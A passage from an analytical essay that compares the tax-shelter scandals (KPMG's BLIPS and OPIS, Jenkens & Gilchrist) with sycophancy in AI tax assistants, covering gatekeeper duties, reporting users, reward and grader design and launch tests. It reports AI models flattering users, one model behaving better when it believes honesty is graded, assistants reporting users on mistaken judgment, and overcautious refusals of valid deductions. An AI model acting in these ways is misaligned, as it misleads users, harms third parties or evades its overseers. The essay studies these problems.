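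The two theories still lead to different answers about an owner who tells the truth, discloses the scheme and has a 35% chance of winning. The agent theory is stronger in this case because the government can see the claim and contest it. If the owner won't disclose the scheme, the gatekeeper theory is stronger because the scheme's value depends mainly on nobody noticing it.

The number of people an assistant serves is another reason for it to act as a gatekeeper. One such scheme costs each American about half a cent, which hardly seems like serious harm to anyone. But the same model would give the same help to everyone who asked, and if 875 owners like this one used the scheme, federal revenue would fall by as much as it did because of BLIPS.

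### Objections to a wider duty

When an assistant refuses a request, the user may call it paternalistic. Paternalism means overriding people for their own benefit, so the complaint is fair if the assistant refuses because the user might lose money, or hides a legal argument from him for his own good. The complaint doesn't apply if the assistant refuses because of the cost to other taxpayers.

Unequal access is a more serious objection. Hatfield's textbook *Ethics of Tax Lawyering* notes that a lawyer's tax advice is rarely worth the fee unless a substantial amount is involved. People with less at stake may have only an AI assistant, so if the assistant is strict, only the rich would get aggressive advice. A developer can reduce this problem by having the assistant refuse to help only with transactions that have no purpose except saving tax. On ordinary deductions, the assistant could press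 an arguable point as far as a paid preparer would. Some people of modest means would still lose help that a wealthy client could buy, and the developer would have to accept that.

A wider duty also gives a few companies power over which lawful arguments hundreds of millions of people hear. There is already evidence that models push their own opinions, often without disclosing them. A developer could limit this power by adopting a public standard, such as the more-likely-than-not test for shelters, and publishing its policy, so that the model doesn't apply its own idea of a fair tax. But it can't avoid choosing whose interests to favor. If it trains an assistant to please users, it has already favored them over everyone else, even if nobody at the company meant to.

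Privacy matters because clients withhold facts from advisors they distrust. An advisor who doesn't know the facts can't tell a client what the law requires, which is bad for both the client and the Treasury. But an advisor can refuse to help without revealing anything to the government, so privacy is mainly an objection to reporting clients.

### Should an assistant report its user?

The argument for reporting is that the other responses leave the owner free to try again elsewhere. The IRS also needs help finding shelters. Johnson told the Senate that the agency's Office of Tax Shelter Analysis had seven analysts, one manager and no attorneys in 2003. About 70 IRS attorneys did work on shelters in another part of the agency.

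An office that small would struggle with inaccurate reports. Suppose an assistant has a million conversations about aggressive tax planning, and one in a thousand involves fraud. If it reports 90% of the frauds and 1% of the other conversations, the IRS gets 900 useful reports and 9,990 useless ones. Each of those eight employees would have had more than 1,300 to check. Some of the useless reports would concern people writing a novel or studying for an exam. Others would concern researchers like Blair-Stanek and colleagues, who gave AI models dozens of abusive schemes to help the IRS.

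A human lawyer generally has to keep a client's confidences. Since 2003 the ABA's model rules have allowed, but not required, a lawyer to reveal a client's crime or fraud if it threatens serious financial harm and the client has used the lawyer's services to further it. An arguable position based on true facts isn't fraud, so a lawyer who reported the business owner would probably break the rules. An assistant that reported him would give him less protection than even a strict gatekeeper would.

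A false report can also harm someone before anybody checks it. Suppose an assistant with access to the web mistakes a shopkeeper's question about a lawful deduction for a plan to commit fraud, and sends the IRS a tip. The shopkeeper could face an audit before anyone at the developer knew about the tip, and might never learn what prompted it.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both told their models not to report people on their own initiative. The 2025 version of OpenAI's rules bars models from making it a goal to enforce laws or morality. Anthropic accepts that unauthorized reporting of severe misconduct could be justified in principle, but asks Claude to basically rule it out for now because Claude's judgment isn't good enough yet. Anthropic puts safety above ethics for a similar reason, saying that mistaken beliefs can lead current models to act harmfully.

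A developer's staff could still decide to report a user. They can read the whole conversation, check some of the facts and take responsibility for a mistake. The developer would have to warn users of this, and a user planning a fraud would then probably leave out the incriminating details.

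## Rules on the content of advice and on who rewards it

A developer that won't let its assistant report users can still try to make the assistant's advice honest. Congress and federal regulators tried to do the same with tax advisors after the shelter scandals. Some rules specified what a tax opinion had to contain, while others changed what the advisor or the client could gain from a favorable one. There is little direct evidence that either kind made tax advice more honest. The best evidence on changing an advisor's incentives comes from pollution audits in India.

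### Disclaimers on every email

In 2004 the Treasury added section 10.35 to Circular 230, setting detailed requirements for "covered opinions." These included advice a client might use as a defense against penalties and advice a promoter would use to sell a transaction. The writer had to set out the facts, apply the law to them and state a conclusion. In a marketing opinion, the writer also had to say that it was written for marketing and tell the taxpayer to consult an independent advisor. The writer had to disclose certain ties to the promoter as well, information that would have helped Brown & Wood's clients in 1999.

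Practitioners could take most ordinary messages outside the rule by adding a sentence saying that the client couldn't use the advice to avoid penalties. Adding this disclaimer was quicker than deciding whether an email was a covered opinion, which could take hours, so lawyers and accountants put it on everything. When the Treasury repealed the rule in June 2014, it acknowledged in the Federal Register (2014) that the disclaimer routinely appeared on messages containing no tax advice. The tax lawyer Kathleen Ferrell said in Freda's *New Principles Standard in Circular 230 Applauded as Covered Opinion Rules Die* (2014) that the rules had led to disclaimers on everything but hadn't improved the advice.

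The Treasury estimated that repeal would save at least $5,333,200. It assumed that 100,000 practitioners each spent about eight minutes on the required disclosures, which works out at $400 an hour. The figure leaves out the time they spent deciding whether the rule applied. Even so, the government lost more than that, about $8 million, on one BLIPS buyer, so the rule would have been cheap if it had prevented a few such sales. The stronger argument for repeal was that nobody could point to a benefit, but most of the evidence for that is complaints from the people who had to comply.

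A law requiring AI assistants to attach a warning to every answer about tax would probably have the same result. Suppose one answer in five is unsound. If every answer carries the warning, it doesn't help users tell which ones are unsound. If the warning appears on 80% of the unsound answers and 10% of the sound ones, an answer that carries it has a 67% chance of being unsound, up from 20%.

Lawyers had a better excuse for boilerplate than a developer does, because tailoring a caution to each email would have taken them hours, while a model can write a specific one in a few seconds. But if graders give credit for any caution, training will make the model attach one to every answer. The habit can also continue after the rule ends. Another lawyer told Freda that her firm would keep using a disclaimer where appropriate, without the reference to Circular 230.

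### Facts the advisor should doubt

The replacement, section 10.37, applies one standard to all written tax advice. A practitioner may not rely on a client's statement if he knows or reasonably should know that it is incorrect, incomplete or inconsistent. The advice no longer has to list every fact and assumption, so the IRS judges the work behind it more than its format. KPMG would have had trouble defending its BLIPS letters under this standard by February 2000, when Philip Wiesner questioned the clients' claims that they had expected a profit.

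A developer can write similar duties into a reward signal. Mohsin and Fox (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, argue that a single score doesn't distinguish abandoning a correct answer when the user pushes from ignoring the evidence in the conversation. They used five scores instead, for resisting pressure, following the supplied context, keeping a consistent position, avoiding empty agreement and getting the facts right. Sycophancy fell in all five models they trained. It fell by up to 17 percentage points on a separate test in which the user hints at an answer, a form of pressure the training hadn't included.

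In tax, however, the client supplies the context. King & Spalding followed it when the firm assumed that Long-Term Capital Management had a business purpose. Under Section 10.37, an advisor should doubt such a statement, but a model that scores well for following the context may accept it.

An assistant also has less reason than KPMG had to doubt what it is told. Wiesner could compare 66 deals, but an assistant that helped 66 owners in separate conversations would see only one owner's story in each. A user who admits that he expects no profit can open a new conversation and leave that out. The developer could look for such patterns across conversations, but only by examining what its users had written.

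In Bloomberg Government's *Don't Trust AI, Always Verify. Tax Law Still Needs Humans* (2026), tax practitioner Pramod Kumar Siva warns that a lawyer may accept a favorable result more easily because a "smart machine" produced it. He proposes that Circular 230 treat reliance on unverified AI output as a breach of diligence, and that firms keep usage logs and verification records. The duty to verify makes sense, but the records could easily become a formality, like the old disclaimers, since a busy firm can fill in a log without checking anything.

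### Opinions from advisors with a stake in the deal

In October 2004 Congress created a separate penalty for listed transactions and certain other deals that taxpayers must report to the IRS. The IRS's *Temporary rules under section 6662A and sections 6662 and 6664, as amended* (2005) explain how it works. The penalty is 20% of the unpaid tax, or 30% if the taxpayer didn't disclose the deal. To avoid the 20% penalty, a taxpayer who disclosed must have had substantial authority for the position and reasonably believed it was more likely than not correct.

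The taxpayer can't prove that belief with an opinion from an advisor who:

- took part in organizing, managing, promoting or selling the deal as one of its paid material advisors,
- received payment for it from a material advisor, or
- had a fee that depended on the tax benefit surviving.

Nor does an opinion count if it relies on unreasonable assumptions.

KPMG's BLIPS letters would fail because the firm designed and sold the product. Brown & Wood's would fail because it had agreed with KPMG to develop products together and share the fees. As far as we know, King & Spalding had no such arrangement, but its assumptions would disqualify its opinion anyway.

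Under the older rules, a court had to decide whether each buyer had been sincere. Alvarez & Marsal (2011), a consulting firm, describes two cases, *Klamath* and *NPR Investments*, in which partners of a law firm had bought BLIPS and a related shelter. The trial courts let the partners rely on the opinions they had received, partly because they had asked about conflicts of interest and gone over the opinion with their accountant. After 2004, even a sincere buyer could not rely on a disqualified advisor. According to an IRS (2009) email, there was an exception if the deal was made and the client received the opinion before the law passed, so the rule mostly did not apply to the shelters that had prompted it.

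The law also left the client free to choose and pay the advisor. A promoter may recommend a lawyer as long as the two have no understanding that the opinion will be favorable, but a promoter who already knows the lawyer's views doesn't need such an understanding. If one independent lawyer in five would approve a bad shelter, a client who asks ten has an 89% chance of getting at least one approval.

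Shopping for an answer is much easier with an AI assistant. If it approves a doubtful deduction in one fresh conversation out of five, a user who asks ten times has roughly the same 89% chance of getting at least one approval, and asking takes only a few minutes. A developer could adapt the 2004 rule by refusing to count favorable test results from any grader trained on the same approval data as the assistant. This would exclude tests like the one that misled OpenAI about GPT-4o, but it wouldn't stop users from asking again.

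### A penalty that ignores good faith

In 2010 Congress wrote the economic substance test into the tax code. To pass, a transaction must make a real change in the taxpayer's position and have a substantial purpose besides saving federal income tax. *26 U.S.C. § 6664*, as published by OpenJurist, removes the good-faith defense to the penalty for failing the test, for transactions entered into after March 30, 2010. A client whose deal fails therefore owes the penalty even if he bought professional opinions supporting it.

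An opinion therefore gives no protection against that penalty. Whether a client would then pay only for accuracy depends on the chance of an audit. In the BLIPS example, the client saves $4 million in tax and pays $1.05 million to the bank, KPMG and the managers. Suppose he has an 80% chance of losing if audited and the penalty is 20%.

| Chance of audit | Average cost of buying the shelter | Cost of paying the tax |
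|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.43 million | $4 million |
| 77% | about $4 million | $4 million |
| 100% | $4.89 million | $4 million |

An honest opinion would not change a client's purely financial decision when the chance of an audit is below 77%. The statute can make accurate advice valuable, but only to clients who expect an audit. Court records don't show how many shelters the statute prevented, because a shelter that nobody sells never reaches court.

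People who ask a chatbot about tax are already in a similar position, since its approval gives them almost no protection from penalties. But the people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated approving replies more highly even though no legal benefit was at stake. This suggests that making an opinion legally worthless would not remove all demand for it, because people also enjoy hearing that they are right.

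### Fees that depend on the answer

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 to oversee the auditors of public companies, restricted the fees themselves. Under its Rule 3521, a firm isn't independent of a company it audits if it sells that company anything for a contingent fee, meaning one that depends on the result. Rule 3522 bars the firm from marketing, planning or supporting confidential tax transactions for the company. It also bars this work on aggressive transactions that the firm itself recommended, unless the tax treatment is more likely than not to be allowable.

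A weakness of the threshold is that the firm makes the initial judgment about whether it has met it. KPMG thought BLIPS was more likely than not to succeed. The rule does treat listed transactions as aggressive, but the IRS listed BLIPS only after KPMG had been selling it for almost a year. The Board also explained in the Federal Register (2006) that its rules didn't restrict sales of the same services to other companies, so a firm could still offer a shelter to its competitors' audit clients.

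Researchers have studied these rules more closely than most of the others, but mainly to see whether they improved audits. Lennox (2016), in *Did the PCAOB's restrictions on auditors' tax services improve audit quality?*, compared companies that sharply cut their purchases of tax services from their auditors with companies that didn't. He found no difference between the two groups in how misstatements or warnings about a company's survival changed. *The PCAOB's 2006 Tax Service Restrictions and Earnings Management* (2025) looked for subtler manipulation of profits in 20,043 annual company records and also found no detectable effect from the restrictions.

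Notbohm and Valencia (2021), in *Audit quality effects of the PCAOB's 2006 tax service restrictions*, did find an improvement, but only after narrowing the comparison to the companies most affected. These were clients of the four largest firms that had paid their auditor at least $100,000 for tax services and then cut that spending by at least 75%. An average over thousands of companies could easily hide a change in this group, but researchers who keep narrowing a sample are also more likely to find something by chance. None of the three studies measured whether the tax advice itself became more honest, and a company that stopped buying a shelter from its auditor may have bought one elsewhere.

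Courts limited the Treasury's power to regulate fees and preparers. In *Ridgely v. Lew* (2014), the accountants' newsletter Tax Stringer reports, a federal district court held that the IRS couldn't regulate contingent fees for "ordinary refund claims," which a practitioner prepares before any examination. *Loving v. IRS*, decided the same year, ended the IRS's program for registering return preparers. In December 2024 the IRS (2024) proposed amendments to Circular 230 in response to such changes in the law. The amendments would drop the existing bar on contingent fees but treat accepting one as disreputable conduct in certain situations, according to Current Federal Tax Developments' *IRS Proposes Changes to Circular 230* (2024). The Journal of Accountancy's *IRS outlines AI risks, Circular 230 duties for tax practitioners* reports that in June 2026 the IRS said it would merge the office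 that disciplines practitioners with the one that runs preparers' identification numbers. The merger doesn't by itself restore any authority the IRS lost in *Loving*.

User approval resembles a contingent fee because the AI advisor's score depends on how the client receives the answer. It is a worse incentive in one respect. An advisor who must refund the fee if the client loses shares at least a little of the client's risk, but an AI advisor keeps its thumbs-up even if the client loses an audit three years later.

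### Penalties on preparers

Section 6694 of the tax code penalizes paid preparers for taking positions that are too weak. Congress raised the standard in 2007, and the Treasury had to revise its penalty regulations and Circular 230 as a result, according to The Tax Adviser. The change created a conflict between preparers and their clients. Suppose a position had a 45% chance of success. That was probably enough for the client, who needed only substantial authority to avoid a penalty. The preparer needed more than 50% unless the return disclosed the position, so he had a reason to urge a disclosure that the client didn't need and that might attract an audit. Congress removed this conflict in 2008 by matching the preparer's ordinary standard to the client's.

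Developers can penalize a model during training in much the same way. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) describes earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, who trained a simple detector to recognize sycophancy in a reward model's internal activity and used it to adjust that model's scores. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers then measurably reduced sycophancy in several open models.

A training penalty can be small and still work because the detector can examine every answer in training, while the IRS examines only a small share of returns. But the detector's mistakes also affect every answer. If it reacts to any agreement, it will penalize the model for telling a user that a valid deduction is valid. A developer that is penalized for each deduction its assistant wrongly supports, but never for one it wrongly rejects, has the same incentive as a preparer in 2007 and will end up with an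 overcautious assistant.

### Auditors the factory couldn't choose

Under all these reforms, clients still chose and paid their own advisors. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat changed that arrangement for environmental auditors. Industrial plants there had to have private auditors measure their pollution, and each plant normally chose and paid its own. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true emissions were typically higher.

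The experiment lasted two years and covered 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat, according to 3ie, an organization that promotes impact evaluations. The researchers left 240 of the plants as they were. For the other 233, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent agencies rechecked these auditors' reports at random. In the second year, the auditors also received a bonus for accuracy.

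Auditors in the new system reported more truthfully, and the plants they audited polluted less. The drop in pollution matters more for third parties. Once a plant couldn't count on a favorable audit report, it had a reason to clean up, just as a client who can't get a favorable opinion has less reason to buy a tax shelter.

This is much better evidence than anything from the American tax reforms, because the plants that got the new system were chosen at random. But all of those plants got the random assignment of auditors, the central pool and the back-checks together, so we can't tell which had the most effect. A developer that copied only one of them might get a much smaller benefit.

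| In Gujarat | When training an assistant |
|---|---|
| The plant can't choose its auditor | The team that wants to release the model can't choose the graders |
| Auditors earn a fixed fee from a pool | Graders earn the same whether or not they like an answer |
| An independent agency checks some reports | Outside experts regrade some answers without seeing the first grade |
| Accurate auditors earn a bonus | Graders earn more when they match the experts |

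The main difference is that an inspector can measure a chimney's emissions again, while a second expert who regrades an unsettled tax question may just disagree with the first. A bonus for matching the second expert's grades would teach graders his opinions. The system should work best on questions with a clear answer, where approval training probably does the least damage. The plants in the experiment also couldn't leave for a more lenient system, while a user who dislikes a strict assistant can switch to another.

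### Taking approval out of the reward

The simplest counterpart to the central pool is to give user approval a lower weight or none. In the earlier example of the designer's holiday, lowering the weight from 0.5 to 0.4 was enough for the candid answer to score highest. But developers lose information this way. A thumbs-down may mean that the user disliked the truth, but it may also mean that the answer was confusing or missed the question.

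*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) tests a reward that uses no human ratings and no answer key. The reward is based on the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method for scoring surveys in which each respondent answers a question and predicts how others will answer. An answer earns more if it is more common than the group predicted. The paper uses several answers from one model to the same question in place of respondents. The researchers prove that, when the group is very large, a sycophantic answer earns less on average than an honest one.

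In their experiments, the improvement seemed to come from giving rarer answers a higher reward. That is a little worrying, since an answer to a tax question can be rare because it is wrong. The researchers say they aimed to reduce sycophancy rather than improve accuracy, so a developer would still need some other way to check that answers are legally correct.

Removing user approval as a reward also doesn't undo what a model learned earlier. SmolLM3 3B learned most of its tendency to validate users from example conversations, so a developer would have to fix those too.

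### Graders who don't know what the user wants

Tax professionals who knew the client's preferred answer looked for cases that supported it, so hiding the preference is an obvious remedy. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) uses a version of it. The researchers wrote a second copy of each multiple-choice question, in which the user says he prefers a wrong answer. They had the model answer the original question, then trained it to give the same response to the second copy. The user's preference can't affect the target answer, because the model produced that answer without seeing the preference.

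The method needs fresh answers from the current model. The researchers also tried answers that an earlier team had collected from the older GPT-3.5-Turbo, and warn that training on such data can leave a model with outdated standards and weaker abilities. They therefore tested for lost ability as well as sycophancy, using ordinary exam questions with no hint from the user.

Hiding a user's wish from a grader is easy with an exam question but harder with a tax question, where the person's purpose can decide the legal answer. A developer can delete the designer's sentence "I'd love to deduct this trip," but deleting "I went to Italy mainly to meet a client" would remove a legally relevant fact. She may also have written that second sentence because she wants the deduction, and a blind grader can't tell whether that wish shaped her account of the facts.

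### A rating for the tenant

A developer could make the score reflect other people's interests by asking some raters to judge each answer on behalf of the people it affects. Hiding the user's wishes doesn't do this. The crowdworkers for Anthropic's public dataset judged answers as if they had written the request, and a developer could easily tell other raters to imagine receiving the landlord's letter.

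Even a small weight could matter. Suppose approval has a weight of 0.5 in the earlier example of the designer's holiday. A rater who represents other taxpayers scores the candid answer 0.8 and the pleasing one 0.3, and the developer combines this rating with the original score.

| Weight on the outside rater | Candid answer | Pleasing answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.705 |
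| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.66 |

A rater who speaks for the tenant is also biased, and may mark down any letter that asks the tenant for money, including money she owes. The developer would have to tell the rater to object to false statements and baseless threats but not to lawful demands. For an arguable tax shelter, the developer would have to choose between the agent and gatekeeper views of the advisor. The studies of training methods in this section measure whether the model gives the user a better answer, so they don't show how well third-party ratings would work.

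### Tests that can stop a launch

After the faulty GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would let problems such as sycophancy block a launch. A test that can block a launch is the closest thing an assistant has to KPMG's review of BLIPS. Its value depends on whether the developer acts on an inconvenient result. KPMG's reviewers had the power to stop BLIPS but gave it up after three months, so a developer should set the passing score before anyone knows how the new model did.

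An average can also hide the failure that matters most, as it did in Williams and colleagues' simulation. If a model encourages harmful plans only with the 2% of users who are vulnerable, it fails about 20 times in a test of 1,000 typical conversations and passes any limit above 2%, but it fails every time in a test of only those users. Notbohm and Valencia found their effect by looking separately at the most affected companies, and a launch test should also look separately at the most affected users and third parties.

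A model that behaves well because it expects to be graded may pass every test. The late version of o3 kept its promise far more often when it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

### How much sycophancy falls, and at what cost

Telling a model to be careful seems to achieve much less than training it. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) compared simple instructions with training that rewarded better reasoning. Asking a model to reason step by step sometimes made it more sycophantic, apparently because it spent longer on the user's suggestion without questioning it. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) tested four countermeasures on three models in several languages, and the best single one worked considerably better than such instructions.

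| Method | Change |
|---|---|
| Training on better reasoning | Truthful answers up 31.9% to 46.4% |
| Asking the model to check the question or its answer | Truthful answers up 1.6% to 3.6% |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Truthful answers down by as much as 6.4% |
| Best single countermeasure, Llama | Sycophancy down 22.6 to 28.0 points |
| Best single countermeasure, Qwen | Sycophancy down 26.7 to 34.1 points |
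| Best single countermeasure, GPT | Sycophancy down 16.4 to 18.2 points |

The two studies used different tests, so the table can't show which study's methods work better. A 17-point fall is also a much larger proportional reduction from a starting rate of 20% than from one of 80%. The results of the multilingual study suggest that weaker models remain sycophantic partly because they lack knowledge, which a better reward signal can't supply. A model without the right answer in a given language has little basis for rejecting the user's suggestion.

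*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that a model trained to resist its users may also become too firm and stop changing its mind when it should. Suppose an assistant tells 100 people that a deduction isn't allowed, and all of them object. Of these, 70 just insist, while the other 30 mention a fact that makes the deduction valid. An assistant that always gives in is right 30 times, one that never changes its answer is right 70 times, and one that responds only to new facts is right every time. If the developer tests only with users who are wrong, the stubborn assistant gets the same perfect score as the good one, and the test misses the 30 people who would pay tax they don't owe.

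## Disclosure, penalties and outside inspection

Rules about opinions and fees do little if the IRS never learns that a shelter exists. Since 1984, federal law had required organizers to register tax shelters with the IRS before the first sale, but the penalty for not registering was so low that KPMG could treat it as a business expense. Congress raised the penalties after the scandals, and prosecutors brought cases against the firms and some of their people. AI developers now face early versions of the same pressures from government investigations, lawsuits and outside inspectors.

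### The price of not registering OPIS

In May 1998 KPMG was preparing to sell OPIS. Gregg Ritchie, who led one of the firm's shelter development groups, wrote to Jeffrey Stein recommending that KPMG not register it. Frontline's *Tax Me If You Can* reproduces the memo, in which Ritchie assumed for the sake of argument that the law required registration. He estimated that an average deal would earn KPMG $360,000 in fees and expose it to a penalty of at most $31,000. On those figures, KPMG would profit without registering even if the IRS caught every deal. He suggested setting aside part of the fees as a reserve.

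The penalty was low because it did not depend on what KPMG earned or what the Treasury lost. According to a colleague's note attached to the memo, it was the greater of $500 or 1% of the money invested in the shelter. A separate penalty for promoting abusive shelters was at most $1,000 per activity. Senator Levin called that fine "a big joke" and compared it to a parking ticket, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Panel Urges Crackdown on Tax Shelter Abuse*.

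Ritchie also argued that KPMG's competitors didn't register their products, so a firm that did would be at a severe disadvantage. Former IRS officials at KPMG had told him that the agency made little effort to enforce the registration rule. His fairest point was that Congress had written the rule with older kinds of shelter in mind, which made it hard to apply to OPIS. He expected leniency because of this difficulty, though it was really a reason to ask the IRS what the rule meant.

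At $31,000 each, the penalties on all 111 OPIS sales would have come to about $3.4 million. In 2005 KPMG agreed to pay $100 million in civil fines for failing to register OPIS and three other shelters. Ritchie may have read the penalty rules correctly, but he left out the chance of a criminal case.

### Lists of shelters and lists of clients

The present system relies on reports from both taxpayers and their advisors. A taxpayer who takes part in a reportable transaction must describe it on a form filed with the tax return. Reportable transactions include listed transactions and "transactions of interest," which the IRS suspects are abusive but doesn't yet know enough about to list. The main advisors must report the deal separately and keep a list of the clients who used it. If a client doesn't report the deal, the IRS may still find the client's name on an advisor's list.

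An advisor can refuse to hand over the list. When the IRS doesn't know the clients' names, it can ask a court to approve a John Doe summons, which orders someone to identify the members of an unnamed group. The IRS must show that the group is identifiable, that there is a reasonable basis to believe its members may have broken tax law, and that it can't readily get the names elsewhere. The Department of Justice's *Jenkens & Gilchrist Ordered to Disclose Client Identities* (2004) reports that in May 2004 a federal court ordered the law firm to comply with summonses for the names of its shelter clients.

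The names helped the IRS collect money from taxpayers who had used the shelters. By August 2005, according to the IRS, taxpayers had paid more than $3.7 billion under a settlement offer for BLIPS and related shelters.

### The penalties of 2004

The Senate Finance Committee's *Tax Shelter Transparency Act* (2002), a report on an earlier bill, recommended a new penalty for taxpayers who failed to disclose reportable transactions. Congress adopted one in October 2004 and raised the penalties on advisors.

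| Failure | Earlier penalty | Penalty from 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor doesn't report a listed transaction | $500 or 1% of the investment, whichever is greater | $200,000 or 50% of the advisor's income from it, whichever is greater (75% if intentional) |
| Promoter makes false statements about tax benefits | At most $1,000 per activity | 50% of the income from the activity |
| Advisor doesn't hand over a client list | $50 per name, up to $100,000 a year | $10,000 a day after 20 business days |
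| Individual doesn't disclose a listed transaction | No separate penalty | $100,000 |

In 2010 Congress tied the last penalty to the tax saved and kept $100,000 as the maximum. The 2004 law also gave the IRS more time to challenge returns. The IRS normally has three years, but if a taxpayer hides a listed transaction, the deadline doesn't pass until a year after the IRS gets the information.

If these rules had applied to OPIS, which earned KPMG $28 million, and OPIS had been a listed transaction, intentionally failing to report it would have cost up to $21 million, and false statements about its tax benefits another $14 million. Together, the penalties exceed the revenue. Ignoring KPMG's other costs, concealment would have lost money on average if the chance of paying both penalties was above 80%, whereas under the old rules it would have been profitable even if detection was certain.

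The calculation depends on the shelter being listed. For most other reportable transactions, the penalty on an advisor who doesn't report is a flat $50,000. BLIPS brought in at least $53 million before the IRS listed it, so a similar product could still earn a lot before the larger penalty applied. The penalty for false statements doesn't depend on listing, but the IRS has to find the shelter and show that the promoter knew, or had reason to know, that the statements were false.

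### Prosecuting the firms

In 2005, prosecutors agreed to postpone the criminal charge against KPMG and to drop it if the firm complied with the agreement. KPMG agreed to pay $456 million, made up of $100 million in civil fines, $128 million in fees it gave up, and $228 million for taxes the IRS could no longer collect because KPMG had withheld information until the deadline passed.

The agreement also required KPMG to close two practice areas, including the one that advised wealthy individuals on tax, stop working on pre-packaged tax products, and limit fees that weren't based on hours. Richard Breeden, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, would monitor its compliance for three years, and the IRS would then monitor its tax practice for two more. If KPMG broke the agreement, the government could prosecute it.

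Jenkens & Gilchrist didn't survive. The firm once had more than 600 lawyers and lost about two thirds of them as the investigation intensified and clients sued (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *U.S. Enters Non-Prosecution Agreement with Jenkens & Gilchrist*, 2007). It admitted that some of its lawyers had sold fraudulent shelters with fraudulent opinions. It also accepted a $76 million penalty, partly for breaking the rules on registration and client lists (IRS, 2007).

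That penalty was less than one of the firm's lawyers, Paul Daugerdas, had earned. He personally received more than $95 million in fees from shelters that produced over $7 billion in fraudulent deductions, according to *Former Jenkens & Gilchrist Attorney Sentenced In Manhattan Federal Court* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York). A judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison. The firm closed, even though many of its other lawyers had nothing to do with his work.

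### Prosecuting the people

In December 2008 a jury convicted three men of tax evasion over BLIPS. *Three Defendants in Tax Shelter Fraud Trial Sentenced to Prison* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2009) gives their sentences. John Larson and Robert Pfaff, the former KPMG employees who founded Presidio, were both imprisoned and fined. Larson received 121 months and a $6 million fine, and Pfaff received 97 months and a $3 million fine. Raymond Ruble of Brown & Wood received 78 months. Judge Lewis Kaplan said the men had known they were on the wrong side of the line, and called such a scheme "so raw, so brazen, and so outrageous" that it was a crime rather than bad tax planning. He put the total tax loss from BLIPS at almost $1 billion, less than the $1.4 billion in the internal records.

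The verdict didn't match everything KPMG had admitted. InvestmentNews' *Last of KPMG defendants found guilty* reports that the jury acquitted all three of conspiracy and acquitted David Greenberg, a former KPMG tax partner, of all the evasion charges he faced.

Most of the people who had approved the shelters never stood trial. In *United States v. Stein* (2008), the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal of charges against 13 former KPMG partners and employees, including Ritchie, Stein, John Lanning, Philip Wiesner and Mark Watson. KPMG had commonly paid its people's legal fees. Justice Department policy allowed prosecutors to count such payments against a company when deciding whether to charge it, and they let KPMG know this. The firm then capped the fees at $400,000 per person, paid them only to people who cooperated, and stopped paying anyone who was indicted. The court held that the government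 had in effect caused these restrictions and had violated the defendants' right to counsel.

The threat that made KPMG cooperate therefore also ended the case against the people who had run its tax practice. The 13 included both the sender and the recipient of the OPIS memo. Stein had left KPMG with a three-year consultancy that paid $100,000 a month.

### Shelters after the reforms

Nobody can confidently say how many shelters these measures prevented. Accounting Today reports a government estimate that shelters sold by accounting firms and auditors may have cost $129 billion between 1998 and 2003. The estimate covers only transactions the IRS knew about, and the Government Accountability Office warned that it may include some that were not abusive and count others twice. A lower figure for later years could mean fewer shelters or that promoters were hiding them better.

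Shelters came back in other forms, such as the syndicated conservation easement. A landowner who permanently gives up the right to build on a property can deduct the value of that right as a charitable gift. Promoters bought land through a partnership, sold shares to investors, and got an appraiser to say that the land could have held something very valuable, such as a resort. Suppose an investor pays $100,000 for a share and receives a $400,000 deduction. At a 37% tax rate he saves $148,000, a profit of $48,000, ignoring the land's remaining value.

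Another was micro-captive insurance, in which a business buys insurance from a small company that its owner also controls. The business deducts the premiums. In 2026 the insurer can leave up to $2.9 million of premiums out of its taxable income, according to the Journal of Accountancy. At a 37% rate, deducting that much saves the owner about $1.07 million a year. Many businesses use such insurers to cover real risks, but in abusive versions the insurer charges far too much, pays few claims and lends the money back to the owner.

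BLIPS depended on a strange theory about a loan premium. The newer shelters started from tax breaks that Congress had deliberately created and inflated either the value of the land or the price of the insurance. A legal opinion on such a deal can be right about the law and still support an abusive deduction if the lawyer accepts an inflated appraisal.

Congress eventually limited the easement deduction itself. Since the end of 2022, partnerships generally can't deduct an easement worth more than two and a half times what the partners have invested. An investor who puts in $100,000 and deducts the maximum of $250,000 saves $92,500 at a 37% rate, so the tax saving alone no longer covers the cost. The limit doesn't depend on anyone reporting a deal or on an auditor finding it.

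### The courts and the IRS's lists

The IRS used to list a transaction quickly, by publishing a notice. Taxpayers began to argue that a notice with penalties attached is a regulation, which the IRS must first propose and open to public comment. In March 2022 a federal appeals court agreed in *Mann Construction v. United States*, which concerned a 2007 notice about a type of trust (Steptoe's *Sixth Circuit Invalidates IRS Notice for Violation of Administrative Procedure Act*). The National Law Review counted 36 listed transactions at the time, many of which the IRS had named without taking comments.

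The notice on syndicated easements had the same defect. In a court filing that Tax Notes published, the government admitted that the IRS hadn't followed the comment procedure. In November 2022 the Tax Court set that notice aside in *Green Valley Investors v. Commissioner*, and the IRS listed the deals again in 2024, this time by regulation.

It took even longer to settle the status of micro-captives, and the question is still open.

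| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2016 | The IRS names some micro-captives as transactions of interest in a notice |
| 2021 | The Supreme Court lets an advisory firm, CIC Services, challenge the notice |
| 2022 | A Tennessee court strikes the notice down |
| January 2025 | The IRS issues a regulation that lists the most suspicious deals and names others as transactions of interest |
| March 2026 | The Tennessee court upholds the regulation, and CIC Services appeals |
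| April 2026 | A Texas court strikes down the listing but keeps the milder label |
| June 2026 | Another Texas court upholds the milder label |

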